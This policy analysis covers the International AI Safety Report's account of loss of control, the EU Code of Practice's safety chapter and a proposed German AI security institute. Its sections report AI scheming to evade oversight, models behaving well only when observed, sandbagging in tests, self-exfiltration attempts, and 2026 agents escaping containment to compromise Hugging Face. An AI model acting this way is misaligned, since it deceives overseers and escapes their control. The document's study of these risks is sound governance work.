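The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen passively, when people hand over decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to check, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. In active loss of control, a system undermines oversight, for example by concealing what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. The chapter deals mostly with the active kind because most of the research does.

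Experts disagreed so widely about the likelihood of loss of control that the report gives no estimate. It describes active loss of control as requiring AI systems to have capabilities that let them undermine human control, and to use them.

Experts agreed that the AI systems of January 2025 lacked the capabilities to create any meaningful risk of this kind. But there were early signs of change. Testers commissioned by OpenAI reported that its model o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means achieving a goal by evading oversight. The International AI Safety Report judged that AI was unlikely to acquire the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case it could not be ruled out. Researchers who disagree about the speed of progress can all accept this forecast, and governments can use it to decide which trend to watch.

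Whether an AI system would use such capabilities is harder to judge. A person could instruct it to, and the writers found little research on preventing that. The more common concern is misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Misalignment has two known causes.

The feedback an AI system receives during training can be faulty. In one study, people rated an AI system's summaries under time pressure. The summaries became more convincing but not more accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the raters believed.

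The other cause is that a system can learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location. A more capable system that can tell when someone is watching might make a more dangerous mistake by learning to behave well only then. The writers compare this to a dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is at home.

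They also give reasons for optimism. Training with human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers, and systems usually learn fewer wrong lessons when trained on more varied examples. Researchers were also building AI tools to help people give better feedback.

Mathematical arguments support the opposite conclusion. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off. But some of the main mathematical models behind this argument assume that all possible ways of generalising from training are equally likely, which is false. They also assume that an AI system has "goals", which nobody can observe directly in today's AI systems.

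According to the chapter, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the damage could be severe. Some think humanity could die out. The chapter also notes that researchers have described the path to catastrophe only in broad terms, and that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

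This treatment lets readers see which evidence would strengthen or weaken each view. However, the chapter does not indicate how many experts hold each view, so readers cannot tell a majority from a small minority. Policymakers also have to decide before the experts agree, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave too little time to prepare.

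### What changed by 2026

The findings on AI capabilities soon became outdated. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced results for its model o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had advanced since the report was written.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often. In January 2025 the team had discussed models behaving well under observation mainly as a theoretical problem, but they now warned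 that dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release.

Concern about biological weapons had grown too. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models might help someone create such weapons. But according to the *Second Key Update*, attackers who had ten attempts at slipping harmful instructions past a model's defences still succeeded about half the time.

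The January 2025 consensus on loss of control has held up worst. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) noted that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This escape does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. But it is no longer plausible that existing systems pose no meaningful risk of undermining human control.

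The second full report also has a narrower focus. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. He also wanted to complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The report still covers the labour market and adds chapters on human autonomy and on society's ability to withstand harm from AI. It also uses scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe possible futures more precisely.

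### Which risks KIRA stresses

KIRA has written less about risk in its own name than its staff's work on the report might suggest. Its clearest statement on the subject is the paper on an AI security institute that it sent to the government in March 2025, which also appeared as an essay in the newspaper briefing Tagesspiegel Background. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) describe a race between the leading AI nations in which Germany is "not even in the stadium". They write that the United States and China are betting that AI will become central to the economy within a few years. They worry that the German state will fall behind as the technology becomes more powerful and other countries build the expertise to study it.

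KIRA worries most about risks that grow with a model's capabilities and about governments that cannot assess those risks. Privitera's November 2023 proposal to reserve strict rules for the strongest models fits this emphasis. None of KIRA's three main policy demands is specifically about discrimination, privacy or the environment, which fill three chapters of the 2025 report. The demands also do not depend on a particular view of loss of control. Someone who considers it implausible can still want developers to test whether their models can help with cyberattacks.

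The 2026 edition has a narrower subject than its predecessor and is closer to KIRA's priorities. Bengio attributes the narrower subject to "extensive consultation", and the Bletchley summit had already singled out the risks of frontier AI. Privitera was advising Bengio while the team planned the edition, but that is not evidence that he proposed the change.

### The dispute over long-term and present harms

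Many organisations that work on AI think the debate pays too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich, argued this in a September 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks exist, but object to the outsized attention given to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields, when highly capable models already need regulation. They criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence and calculation. They name neither KIRA nor the International AI Safety Report.

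Much of their argument is against multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. The result is larger than any harm to people alive today, so preventing extinction always takes priority over respecting human rights. The 1 per cent comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, and Müller and Spielkamp consider it a mistake to treat such a figure like the odds of a coin flip. They add that the calculation gives more weight to dangers with a short, simple chain of causes. Human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against serious threats, but that chain of causes is harder to express in a formula.

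They also object that talk of superintelligence makes the technology seem inevitable, so the public discusses how to live with it instead of whether to build it. They say it also lets companies present themselves as responsible without answering for the harm their products do now. AlgorithmWatch has published another essay that calls existential risk the AI industry's most successful strategy. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the Free Democrats, wants more transparency about who funds research on existential risks and who advises politicians.

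The 2025 report partly answers this. Loss of control takes up about ten of the nearly ninety pages on individual risks, slightly fewer than environmental risks. The report gives no probability for loss of control and does not multiply the risk by the number of future people, though one of the three views it describes rests on a milder version of the same reasoning. It also rejects the idea that AI develops by itself, stating that "choices made by people determine its future".

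Some of the report's contributors share the critics' doubts. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor a member of the writing group. Müller and Spielkamp cite an article in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic political intervention.

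This reply works less well for the 2026 edition. Loss of control now fills about eight of the 51 pages on individual risks, or 16 per cent, up from roughly 11 per cent, and the chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright are gone. The forecasts also introduce the kind of expert judgement that Müller and Spielkamp distrust. Bengio can answer that the UN panel covers the broader subjects, but this helps only if governments give the panel as much attention as the report. Meanwhile, the containment failures of summer 2026 have weakened the assumption that autonomous AI will be dangerous only in the distant future.

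KIRA answers implicitly, through its demands. These concern companies that already sell general-purpose AI and a state that already has to deal with them, and they do not require anyone to weigh future generations against the present one. AlgorithmWatch also wants governments to regulate highly capable models now. The two organisations differ over priorities, since AlgorithmWatch starts from the rights of the people affected and KIRA from the capabilities of the strongest models.

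## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2026

The AI Act obliges providers of the strongest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but gives few details about how. The Code of Practice supplies those details. Thirteen independent experts, including Privitera, wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose AI. Privitera helped write the third chapter, Safety and Security, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of these providers at 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

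Negotiators added codes of practice for general-purpose AI during the closed talks of late 2023, apparently in response to the joint paper by Germany, France and Italy. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states had originally proposed them. KIRA's founder therefore helped write a document that came partly from the side KIRA had opposed, although the duties behind it bind all providers, including those that don't sign.

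### What a signature is worth

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs can use the code to show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, how it meets its duties. The Commission has said it will then focus on whether the company keeps its commitments, and it can take them into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and may receive more requests for information.

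Signing the code does not fully protect a company. In the final text of its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that met a harmonised European standard, by contrast, would be legally presumed to comply. The Act treats the code as a stopgap until such a standard exists.

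Companies also had a reason to cooperate while the experts were drafting the code, because the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the code had failed or the AI Office had judged it inadequate.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Companies, civil society organisations and academics could apply to take part, and independent experts could apply to be a chair or vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Almost 430 organisations and individuals answered a public consultation. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the first plenary, held online on 30 September.

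The participants split into four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise their risk management. The unpaid chairs and vice-chairs read the submissions, led the discussions and wrote the text. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, but the chairs did not need their consent and adopted some rules that many participants opposed. European standardisation committees, by contrast, work by consensus.

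| Version | Date | Treatment of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | a list of systemic risks in one section, the measures against them in another |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | one combined section, with performance indicators for each measure |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | a separate document with 16 commitments and the list of risks in an appendix |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | a 40-page chapter with ten commitments, four risks that every signatory must assess, and a duty to look for others |

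The drafters worked quickly, which affected the text. The code grew from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues admitted that they had spent their time refining individual commitments rather than making the parts fit together. In *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they concentrated on simplifying the structure and clarifying the text. They finished the code more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

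The main dispute over content was which risks count as systemic. In the second draft, the AI Office added a note saying that the Act already defines the term and suggesting that the drafters' thoughts on it might belong in the Office's own guidelines. After the third draft, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They objected that providers could now choose whether to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which the negotiators had never intended. The drafters partly reversed this in the final text. Every company must assess only four specified risks, but each must also search for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

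### Privitera's role

The AI Office made Privitera a vice-chair of Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation, which Bengio chaired. The other vice-chair was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge who had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute while advising the British technology secretary. Privitera was also working under Bengio on the International AI Safety Report. They finished its first full edition between the first and second drafts of the code.

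The Commission introduced all the chairs and vice-chairs in a notice of 30 September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished. The notice lists expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance as the selection criteria. It presents Privitera as KIRA's founder and as lead writer of the safety report, but does not explain why he in particular was chosen.

The notice also does not use the phrase "personal capacity". But the AI Office had invited independent experts to apply for these posts, while organisations took part as ordinary members of the working groups. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs call themselves "independent AI experts" appointed by the Commission. Privitera therefore held the post as an individual, and KIRA itself was not one of the drafters.

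KIRA was eligible to submit comments, but no submission is publicly known. A submission would have put Privitera in the awkward position of helping to judge his own organisation's proposals. The Lobbyregister cannot be used to check whether KIRA made one, because it does not cover lobbying of the Commission.

Nobody outside the group can trace a passage to him either. The cover of the final chapter lists nine names from all three working groups on systemic risk, without attributing passages to individuals. The AI Office gave legal advice throughout, and the drafters took comments from hundreds of participants. All chairs and vice-chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

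Privitera's group was originally responsible for the measures that make a model safer or protect it from theft, which became the fifth and sixth commitments in the final text. Working Group 2, chaired by Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, was responsible for the list of risks. The four compulsory risks resemble KIRA's main concerns, but Privitera's group was not originally responsible for them.

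### What a provider must do before release

Suppose a company that has signed the code is training a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The model could help security teams repair their systems, but it could also help criminals break in.

The company first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models. The framework must define trigger points for quick tests during development. For example, the company might run automated hacking exercises each time it doubles the computing power used for training. The framework must also set out levels of risk, the safeguards needed at each level, and an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. The company has to complete the framework at least two weeks before release and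 give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The framework also assigns responsibilities inside the company. The drafters accept, for example, a board committee that oversees risk and an executive who monitors it but does not also run research or product development. The separation matters because a head of product who has promised a launch date has a reason to interpret test results favorably.

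The company then identifies the systemic risks. Every signatory must consider these four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios. In one, a criminal gang with little technical skill uses the model to shut down hospital networks. In another, an AI agent built on the model attacks outside computers without being told to. This scenario would also fall under loss of control.

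To analyse the scenarios, the company collects outside information, such as records of past attacks and interviews with specialists, and tests the model thoroughly. Its testers must use the methods available to the attackers in the scenario, such as retraining the model or connecting it to hacking tools. Otherwise, the tests will underestimate what the model can do. The testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse during a test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may give this estimate as a number or as a rating such as "moderate", so the AI Office may find it hard to compare companies' estimates.

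Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the results with the levels in its framework, which must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. The lower level might be helping trained hackers work faster, and the upper level attacking a well-defended network from start to finish. The company must add a safety margin, since tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. If the model reaches the upper level and the company lacks adequate safeguards, the company may not proceed. It must hold the model back or restrict access to it, add protection, and repeat the assessment.

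This step is the weakest part of the chapter, because each company chooses its own levels and there is no common limit. A company under commercial pressure could define its upper level so generously that none of its models ever reaches it. The AI Office can see the definition and the reasons for it, so the protection depends on whether its staff can recognise a bad definition.

### Safeguards and outside tests

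The company can choose its safety measures as long as they suit the risk and withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. It might filter requests for attack programs, train the model to refuse them, and give the full cyber functions only to security firms it has checked. These measures fail if someone steals the model's parameters, because the thief can run the model without filters and train it to stop refusing.

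The company must therefore also protect the model against theft. At a minimum, it must defend against a private group about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also defend against insiders, which in this chapter include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. It must consider any other attackers it expects, which could include foreign intelligence services if the model is good at hacking. An appendix lists specific measures, including encryption, background checks and isolated test environments. These security duties end if the company publishes the model's parameters for download, but it may do so only if it can still justify the risk.

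Independent evaluators must test the model before release, in addition to the company's own team. The drafters allow two exceptions. A company can skip outside tests if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, which is unlikely for a model with new hacking skills. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty.

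After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

The company puts all this into a model report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which events would undermine its reasoning, such as the discovery of a reliable way round the filter. It adds the test results, any reports by outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see what the model did. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.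 It does not need a permit to release the model, so customers may start using it before the AI Office has finished reading the report. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

### After an incident

If attackers get round the filter a few weeks after release and use the model to break into a hospital group's computer systems, the company has to report this to the AI Office as a serious incident. The deadline depends on the harm.

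| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period begins when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company would have to report the break-in within five days, or within two if it irreversibly disrupted the hospitals' operations. It would then have to update its report at least every four weeks and file a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It would also have to check whether the reasons in its model report still hold. To encourage prompt reporting, the drafters state that a report is not an admission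 of wrongdoing.

The real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 appears to fall under the five-day deadline, since OpenAI has signed the code. An outside break-in is relatively easy to classify, but the chapter gives less guidance on smaller warnings. A company must consider near misses in its own assessments, but it has to report them only as background to a serious incident.

### Objections from both directions

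Industry associations found the final text too burdensome. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group. He considered the code too prescriptive and broader than the Act, which would burden signatories more than other providers. Bitkom objected mainly to the open-ended duty to search for risks. It argued that there are hardly any established methods for identifying and measuring risks to fundamental rights or society, so the duty creates new legal uncertainty for European providers.

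The drafters answer in the chapter's preamble that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, that small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply, and that a provider can use other methods if these work at least as well. They begin each commitment by citing the articles of the Act it is based on. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs also stress the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility for technical change.

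The drafters have the better argument on the scope of the law. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a code that ignored such harm would cover less than the law does. The complaint about prescriptive rules is stronger. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity, whereas the chapter's appendix even specifies the strength of the encryption. A provider can depart from these measures, but only if it finds and justifies alternatives. Bitkom is also right that requiring providers to assess social harm does not give them a method for doing so.

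Members of the European Parliament around the German conservative Axel Voss criticised the same passage for the opposite reason. According to IAPP, they still thought the final code narrowed the scope of the Act. Their complaint has a basis in the text, which always requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks. Under the drafters' compromise, signatories must also consider risks such as discrimination or damage to democratic processes, but they assess these in full only if they conclude that their model poses a systemic risk of that kind. For these other risks, they can also do without measurable levels where such levels are unsuitable. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that two other members, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the result as a first level of protection but worried about how it would work in practice.

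Voss's group also complained about industry access. Most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes. From the start, providers had met the chairs in separate workshops, while other participants shared a few large online meetings in which only some of them could speak. Aleph Alpha, one of the two companies whose interests had figured in the dispute of 2023, writes in *A Signature and a Stance* that it helped shape the code at the AI Office's invitation.

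In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the AI Office said it was holding the workshops because the code is mainly addressed to providers. Under the Act, providers take part in drawing up such a code, while civil society and academics "support the process". The AI Office promised minutes of the workshops to all participants, and the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. This defence is reasonable, since only providers can sign the code and they know their models best, but it does not explain why companies would see the last changes before the lawmakers did.

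### Who signed

Twenty-six companies initially signed the code. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had signed only part of the code. The Commission does not explain the difference, although it notes that new signatures can take time to appear. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral from Europe.

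xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice shows that a company can accept the most demanding chapter and still object to the others.

Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The list does not distinguish between companies that refused to sign and those that never responded. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties as the signatories if they offer such models in the EU.

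The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which is supposed to ensure they apply the code consistently. At the third meeting, they discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of risk and how to recognise harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Both subjects come from the chapter, whose drafters had left the methods open.

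### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose AI have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out. Enforcement starts later, in 2027, for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

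The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right because he deals with such providers directly.

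The requests came in two sets. One concerned model security, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release, all covered by the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and it can fine companies for giving false or misleading information.

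The containment failures of that summer made the matter more urgent. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes his warning that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously threatened a recall over particular incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on the companies' information. This would address the chapter's main weakness, since the Commission could better challenge a company's definition of acceptable risk if it could run its own tests.

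By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had answered questions about safety and security. Mondaq's account gives the same figure for requests about training data, so Arab48 may have merged the two sets. The Commission had not named any company or announced a breach. Virkkunen said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that a scientific panel of 60 experts was advising the Commission.

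Mätzler's analysis of 2 December 2026 still concerns the requests, not any penalty. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

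## The proposal for a German AI security institute, 2024–2026

While Privitera and the other experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, KIRA asked the German government to set up an AI security institute. Such an institute is a state research body that studies and tests advanced AI and advises the government, but does not regulate companies. Britain founded the first in 2023. Some countries call theirs a "safety institute".

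In October 2024 Privitera and Leicht wrote that many countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities, hiring top technical staff and bringing in experts from industry and science. They thought Germany was doing far too little of this, and that the need was urgent partly because the country still had to implement the AI Act. By March 2025 Fox and Leicht had designed an institute that would be separate from the Act's enforcement. They addressed the proposal to the next federal government, which had not yet taken office after the February Bundestag election.

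According to Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2026), KIRA declared the project on 26 March 2025, nine days after the paper appeared. By June 2026, its project description contained two demands that are not in the paper: an exemption from the rule limiting pay in federally funded bodies and, at a later stage, access to classified material.

### Three tasks

Fox and Leicht want to give the institute at most three tasks. It would spot new AI trends early and work out what they mean for politics, advise the federal government on AI and national security, and do technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security.

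If a developer announced a model that could find security flaws in old software, the institute's staff would estimate how soon criminals could get a model with the same ability. They would test the announced model on the kind of software German power companies use and tell the Chancellery how much time the companies have to repair their systems.

The institute would not study the social effects of AI in general or create rules alongside the AI Act. It would do only technical research on safety standards and leave writing them to existing standards bodies. Fox and Leicht expect this narrow remit to keep the institute able to act.

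Fox and Leicht think Germany needs its own experts because it otherwise depends on the United States and Britain to pass on what their institutes learn. Those governments may not share a finding in time if it mainly concerns their own national interests. Even if they do share it, someone in the German government must be able to judge the information and decide what to do with it. Fox and Leicht point to a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, which proposed an American-led AI coalition with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that did not include Germany.

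A German institute could not make its partners share anything either, but it would have its own findings to offer in return, which is how intelligence services usually exchange information.

### A state-owned company

Fox and Leicht propose a limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the federal government and modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds high-risk projects. They hope such a company could react to urgent developments without much bureaucracy and offer competitive terms to specialists from Germany and abroad. They advise against a conventional government authority or a university institute.

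The legal form achieves little by itself. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces much of SPRIND's freedom to a 2023 statute that lets the agency manage 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation itself, carrying money into the next year and moving it between approved purposes. Under the same rule, an institute with €60 million a year could manage €18 million this way, for example to pay for computing power when a developer offers an unreleased model at short notice.

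The statute also deals with pay. The *Besserstellungsverbot* (ban on better treatment) forbids federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, even if they are private companies. SPRIND may decide on exceptions itself where it has compelling reasons. KIRA wants an exemption for the AI institute because the institute would compete with AI companies for staff. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll firm that recorded a 45 per cent rise in pay for AI safety specialists since 2023.

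Britain's experience supports the emphasis on hiring. In its 2026 position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, the digital industry association Bitkom credits light bureaucracy and competitive salaries with helping the British institute recruit leading researchers within eleven weeks. The institute's staff grew from just over 100 in March 2025, on Fox and Leicht's figures, to more than 250 in 2026. But a German pay exemption would address only salaries. Bitkom thinks the mission, the speed of work and the technical quality attract such people more than the money does, and it notes that the British prime minister helped with the recruiting in person.

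KIRA does not explain in the register why it wants the institute to have access to classified material. The likely reason is that tests show only what a model can do. To judge the danger to Germany, the institute would also need to know who is trying to use such models, and the intelligence services hold much of that information. Bitkom also wants the institute to have this access, and thinks that both the access and the pay exemption would need a law. The cabinet could found the company without one, by a simple decision. This may be why both organisations expect the access to come later.

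Fox and Leicht wrote that Britain expected to spend about €60 million a year, and that a similar German budget would show the government took the matter seriously. Pralle and colleagues give a later, higher figure for Britain of £66 million, which Bitkom converts to more than €76 million. Matching Britain's budget would therefore now cost about a quarter more than KIRA's paper suggested. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that but, unlike KIRA, would release the money only as the institute succeeds in hiring top staff.

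Fox and Leicht want the institute to be scientifically and politically independent, but they do not discuss the tension between this aim and its proposed legal form. As sole shareholder of a GmbH, the federal government would appoint the managing director and could issue instructions, though parliament could restrict this in the statute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and gave more weight to innovation and American competitiveness, a cautionary example of political influence. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

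### Could existing authorities do the work?

Fox and Leicht reject two alternatives. The first is the EU's AI Office, which has no mandate for national security because member states have kept that responsibility. It also regulates the companies whose models it examines. Fox and Leicht argue that a purely advisory body could more easily build the trust it needs to work with those companies on security.

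The legal point is sound, but the AI Office and a German institute would test for much the same things. Bitkom wants the institute to concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, which are close to the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must assess. The AI Office uses the results to decide whether a company has met its duties to the EU, whereas the institute would use them to tell ministers in Berlin how exposed German hospitals, banks or power stations are.

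The argument about trust is harder to assess. Companies have voluntarily let the British and American institutes test leading models before release. Bitkom attributes this to the British institute's competence, which benefits the developers, so the absence of regulatory powers may not be the main reason. Pralle and colleagues add that even the British institute may have trouble getting access before release. A German institute would depend on companies' consent, whereas the AI Office can compel them to cooperate.

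Wählisch sees another weakness in voluntary access. An institute that criticises a company too sharply may not get access to its next model, while the company can mention government tests in its publications without disclosing the results. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrections when the institute discovers a serious threat. Fox and Leicht's paper proposes no such procedure. Their institute would inform the government, which would have to find an authority with the power to act.

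The second alternative Fox and Leicht reject is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. In March 2025 the government planned to make it the German market supervisor under the AI Act, and it has since become the centre of national enforcement. According to a Bundestag paper of June 2026, it will also run a coordination centre that offers other authorities training and recommendations for inspections. Fox and Leicht object that national security is outside its remit and that companies would confide less in a regulator.

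Pralle and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer voluntarily shows the institute a dangerous weakness in an unreleased model. If the Bundesnetzagentur learned of the weakness, it could ask the European Commission to use its powers against the developer. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings that do not identify a company. That would protect the developer's confidence, but it could also leave the regulator unaware of a danger that another part of the state knows about.

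Fox and Leicht do not mention the strongest candidate, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung schafft Sicherheitsinstitut für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the BSI handled such tasks until the government decided to create an institute. It already has cybersecurity specialists and contacts with foreign partners. The government could have given it more money and a department for advanced AI, which would have been quicker than founding a company.

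However, several of KIRA's arguments also apply to the BSI. The BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security, and ordinary federal pay rules make it hard to hire people whom AI companies want. Its main subject, cybersecurity, is also narrower than KIRA's, and it has no obvious expertise in whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen.

The case of Anthropic's model Mythos gives some support to the view that Germany lacked capacity. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reported in June 2026 that the model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in some programs. The German government at first had no access to it. Britain's institute published an evaluation of the model's hacking abilities, while the BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had still not run its own tests by October, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*.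 The reason could be the BSI's regulatory powers, a lack of staff or Anthropic's choice of partners, and only the first two would support KIRA's design.

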